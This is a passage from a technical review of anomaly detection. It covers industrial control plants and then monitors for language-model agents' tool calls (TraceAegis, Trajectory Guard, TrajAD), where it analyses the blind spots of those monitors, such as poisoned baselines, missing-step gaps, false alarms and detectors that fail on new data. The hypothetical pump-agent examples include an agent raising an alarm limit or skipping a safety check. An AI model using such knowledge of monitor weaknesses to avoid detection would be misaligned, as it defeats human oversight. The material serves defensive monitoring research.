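Blakely ran a simple limit alarm on the same plant, using a version of the data in which tier 4 readings could leave the permitted range. It raised no false alarms. It caught nothing in the first two tiers because those readings were designed to stay within the range. When readings stuck at an unusual value, it caught 67% of them at tier 3 and 83% at tier 4. But across the eight disturbances that affect a signal with a limit, its median detection rate was zero up to tier 3 and 11% at tier 4, so even severe disturbances mostly stayed within range. The alarm covered only sensors, so it had nothing to check when the disturbance was a change to a setting.

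These results favour running a learned detector alongside fixed limits, at least for early warning. They provide little evidence about replacing limits that protect equipment, a choice that arose in the case of the maintenance forecaster. The plant had no declared limits for its signals, so Blakely derived the permitted ranges from its past readings. He did not test engineering limits such as the 8-bar limit on the water main.

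### What the experiment leaves out

One process is a chemical plant and the other is a sodium loop, so they differ in much more than whether they are simulated. Blakely acknowledges that he cannot attribute the difference in detection to simulation itself.

He also tested the detectors on altered readings from the same period they had learned from. This is a fair way to compare an altered hour with the same hour unaltered, but it gave the baselines no time to go out of date. On the testbeds, outdated baselines pushed false-alarm rates as high as 80%. The detectors' perfect scores at the plant are therefore probably better than an operator would get some months after installing them.

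Because Blakely edited recorded data, no controller could react to the changes. In a running plant, a wrong valve command would also change other readings, which might make the fault easier to detect. Other controls might also partly correct the fault, making it harder to detect. He doesn't know which effect would be stronger. The disturbances also didn't adapt to the detectors, so the rates don't apply to an attacker who knows which detectors are installed and responds to them.

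The plant was also unusually stable. About 96% of the segments in its records were steady operation, and there were no start-ups, shutdowns or periods of trouble. Blakely expects neural detectors to outperform classical ones at plants that often change mode, because neural detectors can learn a different pattern for each mode, but he could not test this in his experiment. He chose the neural detectors' settings once and never tuned them, which may have made them perform worse. The paper is a manuscript he has submitted to a journal, and he discloses that a language model wrote and revised the analysis software, which he reviewed.

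### Thirty methods on a distillation plant

A larger benchmark found a similar gap between simulated and real data, but different methods performed best. In *Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026) tested 26 neural methods and four classical ones on the same simulator as Blakely and on a small distillation plant in Germany. (The real data came from this one plant, not from two pilot plants as Blakely says.) The plant separated or purified three mixtures, and *Steady state time series data from a continuous distillation plant* (2025) lists 28 experiments with 630 hours of steady operation. The faults included clogging, overheating, broken instruments and operators' mistakes. Some occurred naturally, and the researchers caused the rest on purpose.

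The scores below come from Hartung and colleagues' *Supporting Information* (2026). They are F1 scores, modified to measure how well the alarms overlap with each fault in time. OME is a group of synthetic fuel compounds.

| | Simulator | Butanol and water | OME | Water only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 30 methods | 0.859 | 0.538 | 0.629 | 0.428 |
| Best neural method | 0.911 | 0.624 | 0.718 | 0.531 |
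| Best classical method | 0.863 | 0.588 | 0.666 | 0.463 |

The real-plant scores may be even weaker than they look. Faults make up 41% of the test readings for butanol and water, so a detector that flagged everything would get a standard F1 score of 0.58, above the average method's 0.538. The comparison is rough, because the researchers' version of F1 penalises a single long alarm that covers several faults. The simulator, by contrast, is too easy a test. Hartung and colleagues cite an earlier finding that even an untrained neural network can score above 0.93 on it.

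Hartung and colleagues conclude that neural methods consistently beat classical ones on the real data, whereas Blakely found the reverse. Differences between the studies could explain this. Hartung and colleagues spent up to 24 hours of computing time per method searching for good settings, while Blakely gave each detector one fixed configuration. Blakely's disturbances were also artificial changes to a steady process, whereas the distillation faults were physical and the controllers responded to them.

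The neural methods' lead also depends on how the methods are compared. Their average of 0.624 across the three mixtures uses the best of 26 methods for each mixture, which no operator could pick in advance. The best single neural method averages 0.590, compared with 0.562 for the best classical one. On the study's other measure, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds, the classical group had the highest average of any group. Individual rankings also varied widely between mixtures, with one neural method coming first on two and 28th of 30 on the third.

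Hartung and colleagues attribute the gap between simulator and plant to three differences. Faults on the simulator start as sudden steps, whereas clogging and wear develop gradually. Controllers at the plant compensate for faults, so a fault may first appear as a change in control action, such as a higher heating rate, while the controlled temperature hardly moves. The plant's sensors are also 5 to 20 times noisier, with scatter of 0.5–2% instead of about 0.1%. In *NoBOOM*, Wagner, Hartung and colleagues (2025) published the distillation data together with readings from a running process at the chemical company BASF. They had already warned there that simulated data is generally no substitute for real data.

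Noise alone can make an easily detected fault almost undetectable. Suppose a fault raises a reading by 0.4%. On the simulator, where the standard deviation is 0.1%, that is a shift of 4 standard deviations, and a threshold with a 0.1% false-alarm rate catches 82% of the affected readings. If the standard deviation is 2%, the shift is only 0.2 standard deviations, and the threshold catches about 0.2% of the affected readings, hardly more than the false-alarm rate.

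### Failures that look like normal operation

No improvement to the detector can fix that last case if it has only a single reading. Any detector divides the possible readings into a set A that raises an alarm and the rest, which don't. If P is the distribution of readings in normal operation and Q is their distribution during the failure, the false-alarm rate is P(A) and the detection rate is Q(A).

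The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the two probabilities that any set of readings can produce:

TV(P, Q) = max over all sets A of |Q(A) − P(A)|.

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Since the detector's alarm set is one of the sets in this definition, it follows at once that

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ TV(P, Q).

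For normally distributed readings that shift by 0.2 s, the distance is 2Φ(0.1) − 1 ≈ 0.08, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate can therefore catch at most 13% of the affected readings. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the bound is about 8%, but even the best possible detector catches only 0.2%. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test for an upward shift is a simple threshold. At this false-alarm rate the threshold is 3.09 s, and it detects a share of 1 − Φ(3.09 − 0.2) ≈ 0.002.

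Averaging more readings makes the shift much easier to detect. The average of n independent readings has a spread of s ÷ √n, so the shift relative to that spread grows from 0.2 to 0.2 × √n.

| Independent readings | Shift relative to the average's spread | Total variation distance | Best detection at a 0.1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 2 | 0.68 | 14% |
| 400 | 4 | 0.95 | 82% |

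At one reading every 30 seconds, 100 readings take 50 minutes and 400 take three hours and twenty minutes. Greater certainty therefore delays detection, as it did with the CUSUM chart.

The table is slightly unfair to slow detectors because it uses the same false-alarm rate per decision for every detector. A detector that judges one block of 100 readings at a time makes only 29 decisions a day. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, it would raise about three false alarms a day and catch 76% of the shifted blocks instead of 14%.

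The table is optimistic because it assumes independent readings, and consecutive readings from a real plant are rarely independent. If half of each deviation carries over to the next reading, 400 readings contain about as much information as 133 independent ones, and the best detection rate at 0.1% drops from 82% to 22%. The calculation also assumes that the detector's designers knew the direction of the shift, which they usually don't. A detector that has to watch for every kind of change will do worse than the best test for one kind.

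In an extreme case from Blakely's experiment, earlier readings from the plant replaced the live ones, and the best detector in every family scored 0.00 on both processes. Each of those readings came from normal operation, so taken one at a time they have almost the same distribution as normal readings, and the distance between the two distributions is close to zero. A larger neural network would not help, because processing cannot add information that the readings don't contain.

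### Adding another sensor or a model

The bound applies only to the data that the detector receives. A replayed temperature reading may be normal on its own but inconsistent with a live flow meter reading. Adding a signal can never reduce the total variation distance, because a detector can ignore it, and a well-chosen signal can increase the distance greatly.

Suppose the reading that shifts by 0.2 s varies mainly with demand, and a second sensor lets us predict it to within a twentieth of its usual spread. The residual then has a spread of 0.05 s, so the shift is four times as large. A single pair of readings now gives a detection rate of 82%, which took 400 readings without the second sensor. This works only if the fault doesn't affect both sensors. If they share a power supply or a faulty calibration, they may shift together, leaving the residual near zero.

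Information about what the plant is doing can help in the same way. *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies this idea to the Tennessee Eastman simulator, where flows, pressures and temperatures depend on the mix of products. Readings that are normal when the plant makes equal amounts of its two products could point to a fault when the ratio is nine to one.

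The claim that a low bound is only a reason to collect better data is right in principle but limited in practice, because each new set of signals has its own bound. If a failure doesn't change the distribution of any available signal, the operator needs a measurement that the monitor doesn't yet have.

### A digital twin on the water testbeds

A digital twin is a model of a plant that runs alongside it and predicts what its sensors should read. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Kreso, Tarif and colleagues, 2026) builds one for each of the SWaT and WADI testbeds to catch attacks that keep readings within normal bounds. Each twin is a linear model, fitted to normal data, that predicts every reading from the previous state and the control commands. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a prediction with a new measurement,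 then corrects the model's state so that it keeps tracking the plant.

The detector compares the latest 60 residuals with those from normal operation. Its score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

D = ½ × [tr(Σ⁻¹S) − p + mᵀΣ⁻¹m + ln(det Σ ÷ det S)]

Here m and S are the mean and covariance of the 60 residuals, Σ is the covariance in normal operation, p is the number of signals, tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal, and det is its determinant. The term with m is the squared Mahalanobis distance of the average residual. The other terms grow when the residuals vary more or less than usual or when the correlations between them change.

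Suppose two residuals normally have a correlation of 0.9 and then become unrelated, while each keeps its usual mean and spread. Each still looks normal on its own, but D rises from 0 to 3.4. A shift of 0.2 s in a single residual raises D by only 0.02.

| | SWaT: F1 | SWaT: attack readings caught | WADI: F1 | WADI: attack readings caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital twin | 0.832 | 76.6% | 0.615 | 50.5% |
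| TranAD (neural) | 0.825 | 77.2% | 0.602 | 50.1% |
| PCA | 0.651 | 52.8% | 0.395 | 30.6% |

The twin did much better than PCA, which scores each moment separately, so combining memory with a model of the process evidently helps. The twin barely beat TranAD, and its clearest advantage was speed. It flagged one slow manipulation of a tank's water level after 43.5 seconds, while TranAD took 88. The researchers infer that an alarm this early prevents physical damage, but they used recorded data from a single attack, so they could not have observed that.

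They also set a high target for the false-alarm rate, at 1%. SWaT records one reading a second, so the twin could flag about 864 normal readings a day. Many of these would merge into the same alarm because the 60-reading windows overlap, but there would probably still be well over Blakely's three alarms a day.

On WADI, the twin missed about half of the attack readings. Kreso and colleagues attribute this partly to three attacks that changed readings by less than one standard deviation of the normal noise, which they say limits any detector that learns only from normal data. The bound supports this claim for single readings but not for windows of 60. If the readings are independent and the shift lasts for the whole window, the best test at their false-alarm rate would catch a shift of 0.5 standard deviations in 94% of windows and a shift of 0.2 in 22%. The short window, or a linear model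 that doesn't fit WADI well, may therefore explain the low score as much as the size of the attacks does.

The study only partly tests whether a physical model can distinguish cases that a single signal cannot. The twin uses the same sensors as the other detectors, and Kreso and colleagues learned its equations from normal data instead of deriving them from the physics of tanks and pumps. The study does show that using the relations between signals over time works better than judging each moment on its own, and that a simple model can do this about as well as a neural network with a small fraction of the computation. A stronger test would add an independent sensor or build known physical laws into the model. Blakely's April slides list a model with built-in physical constraints among the plans for a parallel project at Argonne.

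## Learning the normal tool calls of a language-model agent

The sensors in these experiments measured physical processes, where flow, pressure and power are related in fairly stable ways. A language-model agent's tool calls are far less regular, because the agent can complete the same task in many valid ways and may use a different one each time. A monitor therefore has to allow for a lot of harmless variation.

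For example, an invented agent that schedules pump maintenance at a water works might normally make six tool calls for each pump:

1. Look up the pump's running hours.
2. Read its recent vibration data.
3. Get the demand forecast for the week.
4. Check that the standby pump is available.
5. Book the pump out of service.
6. Notify the control room.

The first four calls only collect information, so their order doesn't matter. That gives 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 valid sequences, even if the agent never repeats a call or adds an optional one. A conventional program for the same job would use the same sequence every time.

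### How much agents vary

A language model usually picks each word at random from several likely ones, so two runs can differ even if nothing else has changed. ASD's ACSC and its partners add that changes in the surrounding text or the environment may lead agents to respond differently to prompts that look identical. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, point out that each step in a task affects the next, so a small early difference can change the whole path.

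To measure this variation, Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks. The simulated tools always gave the same answer to the same request, so any differences came from the models. For each pair of runs, the similarity of the tool sequences was

1 − (edits needed to turn one sequence into the other ÷ length of the longer sequence).

The average for sequences was 0.87. The arguments, which are the values an agent sends with each call, matched less well, at 0.69 on a similar scale. For vaguely worded tasks, this fell to 0.52. The models are now old, so the exact numbers matter less than the gap between sequences and arguments.

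This similarity score would be a poor way to detect anomalies in the pump agent's tool calls. Swapping two neighbouring look-ups is harmless but takes two edits, which lowers the similarity to 1 − 2/6 = 0.67. Inserting a call that disables an alarm takes one edit and lowers it only to 1 − 1/7 = 0.86. A useful baseline has to capture which changes in order matter.

Yagubyan also found that tasks with more consistent tool sequences succeeded more often (90% compared with 61%), while differences in arguments had no clear relation to success. That is plausible for office work, where searching for "Alice" or "alice" finds the same person. It is less reassuring for a water works, where a difference in one argument can mean booking a pump for Tuesday instead of Thursday. Yagubyan suggests checking only the first two tool calls, because 60% of the divergences between runs began there. But the pump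 agent's first two calls are look-ups, so this check would not cover the fifth call, which is the one that can do harm.

### Repeated runs before a threshold

Richard and colleagues describe a way to measure normal variation before setting a threshold. Testers run the agent many times on the same task, keeping the model version, configuration, tools and starting memory fixed. They record every trace and use the spread between traces as the range of normal variation. They treat behaviour as drift only if it falls outside that range. The researchers warn that a steady overall success rate can hide severe instability in individual tasks, so testers need to examine each task separately.

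Ten runs are enough to estimate an average but not to find the rare valid sequences of tool calls that will later cause false alarms. If a healthy agent uses a certain sequence once in 50 runs, ten runs have an 82% chance of missing it. A hundred runs reduce that chance to 13%, and two hundred to about 2%. Testers would have to repeat these runs for each type of task and after each model update. They would also need simulated tools, because taking a real pump out of service two hundred times is impractical.

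Running the agent repeatedly on the same inputs shows how much its tool calls vary. In service, inputs such as forecasts and vibration readings change, so the normal range must also include the variation seen in live traces. Otherwise, the threshold will be too tight and will flag normal behaviour.

### What the joint guidance recommends

In their May 2026 guidance, ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend monitoring agents while they run, using rules or behavioural baselines, with unusual patterns triggering alerts or pauses. They also want monitors to flag discrepancies between an agent's stated intentions and its observed behaviour. If the pump agent's plan includes a check of the standby pump but the logs contain no such call, someone should investigate. This comparison needs a record that the agent didn't write, so the agencies recommend several independent monitoring systems that compare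 the agent's reports with system logs. They advise operators to run agents where they cannot write to the logs, and to hold any request to delete log entries until a person has reviewed it.

A match between plan and action is weak evidence that the agent is working correctly. An agent that misreads the forecast will plan to book the wrong day and then follow that plan. The agencies also acknowledge that agents' logs can be so large and repetitive that it is hard to extract anything meaningful from them. The agencies don't recommend a particular detection method or a limit on false alarms.

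### TraceAegis and the order of calls

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that needs only the logs of a gateway, software through which all tool calls pass. The gateway records the order of the calls, their inputs and the tools' responses. Using gateway logs fits the advice on independent logs.

The software first sorts the tools into levels. Two tools share a level if past traces contain them in both orders, and a tool that always comes after another gets a later level. For the pump agent, the four look-ups would form level 1, the booking level 2 and the notification level 3. The software then splits each trace into short units with one tool from each level, such as forecast, booking, notification. All 24 valid sequences reduce to the same four units, so harmless swaps no longer change the result.

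Next, a language model reads the content of each unit and writes a rule for when the agent takes the action. In one example, a knee complaint and an arm complaint both led to an orthopaedic referral, so the rule accepts either. To check a new trace, the software looks for units that don't occur in the baseline. If it finds none, a language model compares the trace's content with the rules.

The researchers tested TraceAegis on two agents with simulated services, one that refers patients to hospital departments and one that files purchase requests. They produced 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces for each agent. Half of the abnormal traces had an unfamiliar sequence of tool calls, and the other half had a familiar sequence with the wrong content, such as a psychiatric referral for back pain. For comparison, five language models judged the traces without TraceAegis. The table shows the two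 models that worked best with it. Liu, Ruan and colleagues don't state false-alarm rates, so the rates given here are calculated from their other figures and the 300 normal traces in each test.

| | Caught: model alone | Caught: with TraceAegis | False alarms: model alone | False alarms: with TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, GPT-OSS-120B | 78% | 97% | 2% | 8% |
| Clinic, DeepSeek-V3 | 78% | 96% | 5% | 3% |
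| Purchasing, GPT-OSS-120B | 49% | 93% | 2% | 6% |
| Purchasing, DeepSeek-V3 | 76% | 93% | 4% | 7% |

TraceAegis caught many more anomalies, but in three of the four cases it also raised more false alarms. The choice of language model matters a lot. The smallest, Gemma-3-27B, flagged 36% of normal clinic traces. For the purchasing agent, both models in the table caught all 150 unfamiliar sequences but missed 20 of the 150 familiar sequences with wrong content.

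Splitting the traces into units contributed most to these results. Without it, the F1 score on the clinic data fell from 0.95 to 0.50 with GPT-OSS-120B. In a security exercise on a technology company's agent for finding software flaws, TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 planted changes to the agent's sequence of steps. TraceAegis reports no false-alarm figure for the exercise and no speed for the method. Checking content requires a call to a language model, so it probably takes a noticeable fraction of a second or more.

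### Trajectory Guard and the problem with averages

In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) set out to build a faster detector that compares an agent's task with its steps. A small language model turns each step into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the step's meaning, so steps with similar meanings get similar numbers.

The first attempt averaged the embeddings of all the steps in a trace and looked for unusual averages with three standard detectors. None had an F1 score above 0.69. Averaging fails partly because it dilutes a single bad step. Suppose that, along one direction in the embedding, normal steps vary independently with a standard deviation of s, and one bad step is 5s from normal. In a trace of n steps, it moves the average by 5s ÷ n, while normal averages vary by s ÷ √n. The bad step therefore stands out by only

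(5s ÷ n) ÷ (s ÷ √n) = 5 ÷ √n

standard deviations. That is 2.5 for a trace of four steps and 1 for a trace of 25. An average also discards the order completely. If the pump agent books the outage before it checks the standby pump, the average is the same as in a normal trace.

A second version compared the whole trace with the task. Its F1 score was about 0.82, but it still ignored the order of steps and worked poorly across different trace formats.

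The final version uses two small neural networks. One compresses the task into 128 numbers. The other reads the steps in order, compresses them into another 128 numbers and tries to reconstruct the steps from those. In training, the networks minimise

max(0, d(task, own trace) − d(task, other trace) + 1) + 0.5 × reconstruction error,

where d is the distance between two sets of 128 numbers. The first term pulls a task towards its own trace and away from traces of other tasks, so a plan that doesn't fit the task ends up far from it. The second term teaches the network what a normal sequence looks like, and a badly ordered sequence should be harder to reconstruct. Both terms proved useful. The F1 score on a balanced validation set was 0.82 with the first alone, 0.75 with the second alone and 0.92 with both.

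Advani trained the model on 5,752 normal traces from two public collections, one of customer-service plans in fields such as banking and telecoms, and the other of structured tool calls. The main test used 1,000 other normal traces and 836 altered ones, in which GPT-5 had inserted one to three invalid steps. The model caught 91% of the altered traces. Its precision of 0.94 implies that it wrongly flagged about 5% of the normal traces.

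The comparison also included four language models acting as judges. The best, Gemini 1.5 Flash, caught 98% with slightly lower precision. Trajectory Guard's advantage is speed. It took 32 milliseconds per trace on a graphics processor and 161 on an ordinary processor, compared with 557 to 892 for the language models. Nobody would notice the difference when booking maintenance, but it could matter for an agent that makes many calls a second and has to wait for approval of each one.

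The model does worse on long traces because it compresses every trace, whatever its length, into 128 numbers. Its F1 score was 0.96 for traces of two to five steps and 0.87 for those with more than ten.

### TrajAD and altered traces

TraceAegis and Trajectory Guard learn from normal traces alone, but *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also trains on examples of failure. To create these examples, it takes successful demonstrations of 13 tasks in reasoning, mathematics, programming, web browsing and the control of robots or simulated characters, alters one step in each, and uses a language model to write the remaining steps so that they follow from the error.

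The researchers altered the traces in three ways. Some traces contain faulty reasoning or a wrong tool call that makes the task fail. Others contain pointless loops or detours. In the rest, the agent carries on when it should stop, for example when a tool it needs is missing or the task is already done. The researchers chose which step to alter, so they could label the location of every error. People checked 500 of the altered traces and agreed with the labels about 95% of the time.

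The resulting data has 63,484 traces, half normal and half altered. The researchers used it to train Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to classify each trace as normal or anomalous and identify the first bad step. They kept a tenth of the data for testing and compared the trained model, TrajAD, with four small models without this training.

| | F1 for detection | Error located correctly |
|---|---|---|
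| TrajAD | 0.82 | 54% |
| Qwen3-4B without the training | 0.70 | 6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.68 | 6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.64 | 9% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.31 | 3% |

The training transferred fairly well to a new type of task. A version trained without the robot and character tasks had an F1 score of 0.83 on them, about the same as the version trained with them. But it located only 38% of the errors, compared with 53% for the other version.

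Liu, Zhang and colleagues do not report TrajAD's false-alarm rate or speed. If their precision of 83% and recall of 82% refer to the altered traces, about 17% of normal traces raised an alarm. In Advani's tests, a language model of similar size took about 0.9 seconds per trace, so TrajAD may well take about as long.

The design checks a trace at regular intervals, stops the agent when it finds an error and returns it to the previous step. This works for software but not always for a plant. The agent can cancel a booking, but if a crew has already drained the pump, someone has to refill it.

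### The pump trace with five faults

Nobody has tested these methods on a trace like the pump agent's, so the table shows what their designs imply.

| What the agent does | TraceAegis | Trajectory Guard | TrajAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the pump's vibration alarm limit, using a tool it has never used | Flagged | Probably flagged | Possibly flagged |
| Books the pump out before checking the standby pump | Flagged | Possibly flagged | Possibly flagged |
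| Never checks the standby pump | Probably missed | Possibly flagged | Possibly flagged |
| Books Tuesday, although the forecast shows a peak that day | Probably missed | Probably missed | Possibly flagged |
| Books Tuesday because the forecast is wrong | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The unusual tool call is the easiest to detect. No unit in TraceAegis's baseline contains the tool, and Trajectory Guard's main test consisted of inserted steps much like this one. TrajAD has learned general signs of a bad trace but not this agent's usual behaviour, so it might accept the call if the agent gave a plausible reason. A written list of permitted tools would also catch the call.

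TraceAegis also detects the unusual order, because a level 1 tool comes after a level 2 tool. But this detection depends on a very clean baseline. Once the traces contain two tools in both orders, TraceAegis puts them on the same level, and later data can't separate them. If one baseline trace has the booking before the standby check, TraceAegis will accept that order from then on. This is a more extreme form of the contamination problem on the water testbeds.

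A missing check is harder to detect than a late one. If the agent never checks the standby pump, the trace still splits into three familiar units (running hours, vibration and forecast, each followed by booking and notification). TraceAegis validates the units that are present and doesn't require all four. This is reasonable for the clinic agent, which may refer a patient to one department or two, but a water works would need a separate rule that the standby check must come before every booking.

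If the agent books the wrong day, its sequence of tool calls still looks normal. TraceAegis also checks the content, but its language model is instructed to accept a match if at least one item in each set of conditions is similar. Past bookings probably include every weekday, so the wrong day would probably match. TraceAegis is better at catching a mismatch between categories, such as the psychiatric referral for back pain. Trajectory Guard is trained on traces that contain the agent's steps but not the tools' responses, so it could not compare the booking with the forecast. TrajAD has the best chance of catching the error because it processes the agent's reasoning, its calls and the responses together. A simple rule would be more reliable, such as blocking any booking on a day when forecast demand exceeds what the remaining pumps can supply.

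If the forecast is wrong, the trace is still indistinguishable from a good one. As with the voltage-control agent, only an independent forecast or measurement could reveal the error.

### Artificial anomalies and unfamiliar tasks

Every detection rate above that is reported with a false-alarm rate was measured on anomalies that researchers created deliberately. Advani acknowledges that using GPT-5 to create anomalies risks circularity, and also tested Trajectory Guard on two outside collections. It caught 86% of 3,802 anomalous traces from a security benchmark and 92% of 184 failure logs from multi-agent systems. Neither collection included normal traces, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

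In TrajAD's data, a language model wrote the end of every altered trace, while the normal traces kept their original endings. The detector could therefore have learned to recognise that model's style as well as the errors. The result on unfamiliar tasks doesn't rule this out, because the same process produced those traces.

Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, show that a detector's performance can depend heavily on the data used to train and test it. They trained several detectors of their own, including a copy of a published design, on one collection of agent traces and tested them on another. The AUC fell to between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing. One of the same detectors reached 0.996 when they trained and tested it within the second collection, where fixed phrases made the attacks easy to identify.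 They also found that detectors that relied on knowing the tools did worse than others once more than about half of the tool calls involved unfamiliar tools. They did not run these tests on TraceAegis, Trajectory Guard or TrajAD, but the evaluations of all three are among the eleven whose methods they reviewed.

None of the three methods was tested on infrastructure tasks. The nearest suitable material is probably *AssetOpsBench* (Patel and Zhou, 2025), a benchmark in which agents answer questions about industrial equipment and its maintenance. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) reports that the benchmark now has 467 scenarios and that the best published score is GPT-4.1's, at about 65% of tasks completed. Newer models would probably do better, but if an operator learned a baseline from an agent with that success rate, about a third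 of the traces recorded as normal would contain failures.

### False alarms at an operator's volume

The 10,000 daily actions in the earlier base-rate example would make about 1,000 traces of ten calls each. At that volume, TraceAegis would raise about 33 to 77 false alarms a day with its two best models, Trajectory Guard about 50, and TrajAD about 170. If one trace in 10,000 is harmful, even the lowest of these rates gives more than 300 false alarms for each true alarm.

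Tests understate the share of alarms that would be false in practice, because they contain far more anomalies than an operator would meet. In the evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues reviewed, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets. One of their own detectors had a respectable AUC of 0.879, but it would raise 12 false alarms for every true one if 2% of sessions were attacks. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites a different trace detector that did far worse, flagging two-thirds of normal traces.

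The tests are also too small to show that any of these methods could meet a strict limit on false alarms. If a detector raised no false alarms on 300 normal traces, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1%, because a detector with that rate has about a 5% chance of raising none (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). To support a claim of 0.1%, researchers would need about 3,000 normal traces without a false alarm.

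Advani chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score on balanced data, but an operator could set a higher one to reduce false alarms and accept more misses. TraceAegis gives only a yes or no, so the operator can adjust little besides the language model and its instructions.

A low-volume agent is much easier to monitor. If the pump agent schedules 20 jobs a day, TraceAegis would raise roughly one false alarm a day and TrajAD three or four. A maintenance planner could review those in a few minutes, as long as the agent waits for the planner's decision. The planner could also run the detector for a month without letting it stop anything, which would give about 600 traces and a fair estimate of the detector's false-alarm rate on that agent's work.

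## Slow decline in language-model agents over long use

A language-model agent can get worse over weeks of use, and the change may be too gradual for any single trace to look wrong. A month's trial of a detector is a fair guide to its later performance only if the agent keeps behaving the same way.

### Three causes of change

The supplier may replace the language model. The agent's conversation history and stored memory grow as it works. The work also changes, for example when a town's water demand rises or a utility rewrites its maintenance procedures.

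A model replacement is the easiest to handle because it happens on a particular day. If the supplier announces it in advance, the operator can run the same tests before and after. Suppliers can also change a hosted model without changing its name, so a contract should require notice. Updates elsewhere in the chain can also affect an agent. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) describes a hypothetical hospital where one system's risk scores feed several others. A routine update makes the scores more accurate, but the other systems were tested on the old scores and may perform worse even though nobody has changed them. A new version of the demand forecaster could affect the pump agent in the same way.

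An agent's history grows a little with each message, so a decline caused by that growth has no clear start date. The operator can still log the number of turns since the last reset, and can clear the history on a known date and test the agent before and after.

An operator can date some changes in an agent's work, such as the installation of a new pump, but not gradual ones such as rising demand. Xie also lists changes to the documents an agent retrieves, to its tools and to the policy on what it refuses. Most of these are deliberate updates, so an operator can date them if whoever makes them reports them.

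### Accuracy over a hundred turns

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested whether a growing conversation history lowers accuracy and whether a monitor could give early warning. In a short experiment, three models each attempted 48 arithmetic word problems that arrived in four to nine pieces, one per turn. The models received either the whole conversation or only the user's messages.

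| Model | Solved with its own replies kept | Solved with its own replies removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 69% | 90% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 85% | 96% |
| Mistral-7B | 6% | 35% |

The difference for Llama-4 Scout could be due to chance. Mistral-7B tended to keep requesting information after receiving the last piece, but only when its earlier requests were still in the conversation.

In a longer experiment, Şenol adjusted the difficulty to each model and then ran 30 conversations of 100 turns per model. The model had to keep track of a budget, warehouse stock, container volumes in a laboratory or a chain of project milestones. Each turn contained new events and one question, and a conventional program calculated the right answer. For comparison, Şenol also ran the conversations without any history, giving the models only the new message and a correct summary of the current state from the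 program.

| Model | Full history, turns 1–5 | Full history, turns 6–20 | Full history, turns 21–100 | Correct summary, turns 21–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61% | 25% | 9% | 65% |
| Llama-3 70B | 60% | 31% | 11% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 31% | 8% | 71% |

Harder questions don't explain the fall. In conversations where the questions stayed easy, accuracy after turn 20 was 10–14% with the full history and 82–86% with the summary. But the experiment can't separate the effects of the history's length, the number of updates and the build-up of earlier mistakes, because the summary removes all three at once.

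The models are small or old by current standards, so newer ones probably wouldn't decline by the same amount. Şenol tried to include a stronger model, Gemma 4 31B, but it answered even the hardest questions too accurately in the single-turn calibration. Its single-turn accuracy is little evidence of how it would do after 100 turns.

Many plants could realistically use this remedy, since they usually already keep pump status, running hours and open work orders in a database. The pump agent looks up these facts for each job, so it is probably less prone to decline than an agent that tracks a whole shift's outages in one conversation. Sending the current state also cut the input at turn 100 from tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models process) to a few hundred.

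### Steady replies and wrong answers

The operator of a live agent rarely knows the right answer to every question, so Şenol tracked three scores that can be calculated without those answers. Consistency is how often repeated attempts at a question give the same answer, stability is how similar the text of those attempts is, and coherence is the absence of contradictions between consecutive steps of reasoning. The figures below are for GPT-4o-mini with the full history.

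| | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Stability | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Coherence | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Consistency | 0.79 | 0.64 |

Stability rose and coherence hardly changed while accuracy collapsed. Consistency rose between turns 6 and 15, while accuracy halved, then fell slowly after most of the accuracy had been lost.

If an agent counting chlorine drums at a water works records a delivery of 12 as 2, every later count will be ten too low. The arithmetic is right, each reply fits the one before, and repeated attempts give the same number because they all start from the same wrong figure. In Şenol's similar explanation, a long history seems to anchor the replies to a wrong state, which makes them more alike instead of more erratic.

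A small calculation shows how agreement and accuracy can move in opposite directions. If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and each of four wrong answers 10% of the time, two attempts agree with probability

0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.40.

If the model later gives one wrong answer 90% of the time and the right one 10% of the time, two of its answers agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Its accuracy has dropped from 60% to 10%, but agreement has doubled. The real models did not repeat one wrong answer this often, since their consistency was lower at the end than at the start.

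A baseline of style or consistency can therefore miss a loss of correctness. An alarm for falling stability would never have gone off. An alarm for a change in either direction might have caught the rise, but it would also go off when an agent became steadier for a good reason. In Yagubyan's short office tasks, more consistent tool sequences were associated with more success, so consistency can be a useful guide until the agent is consistently wrong. The trace detectors in the previous section have the same weakness when a familiar sequence of calls contains a wrong figure.

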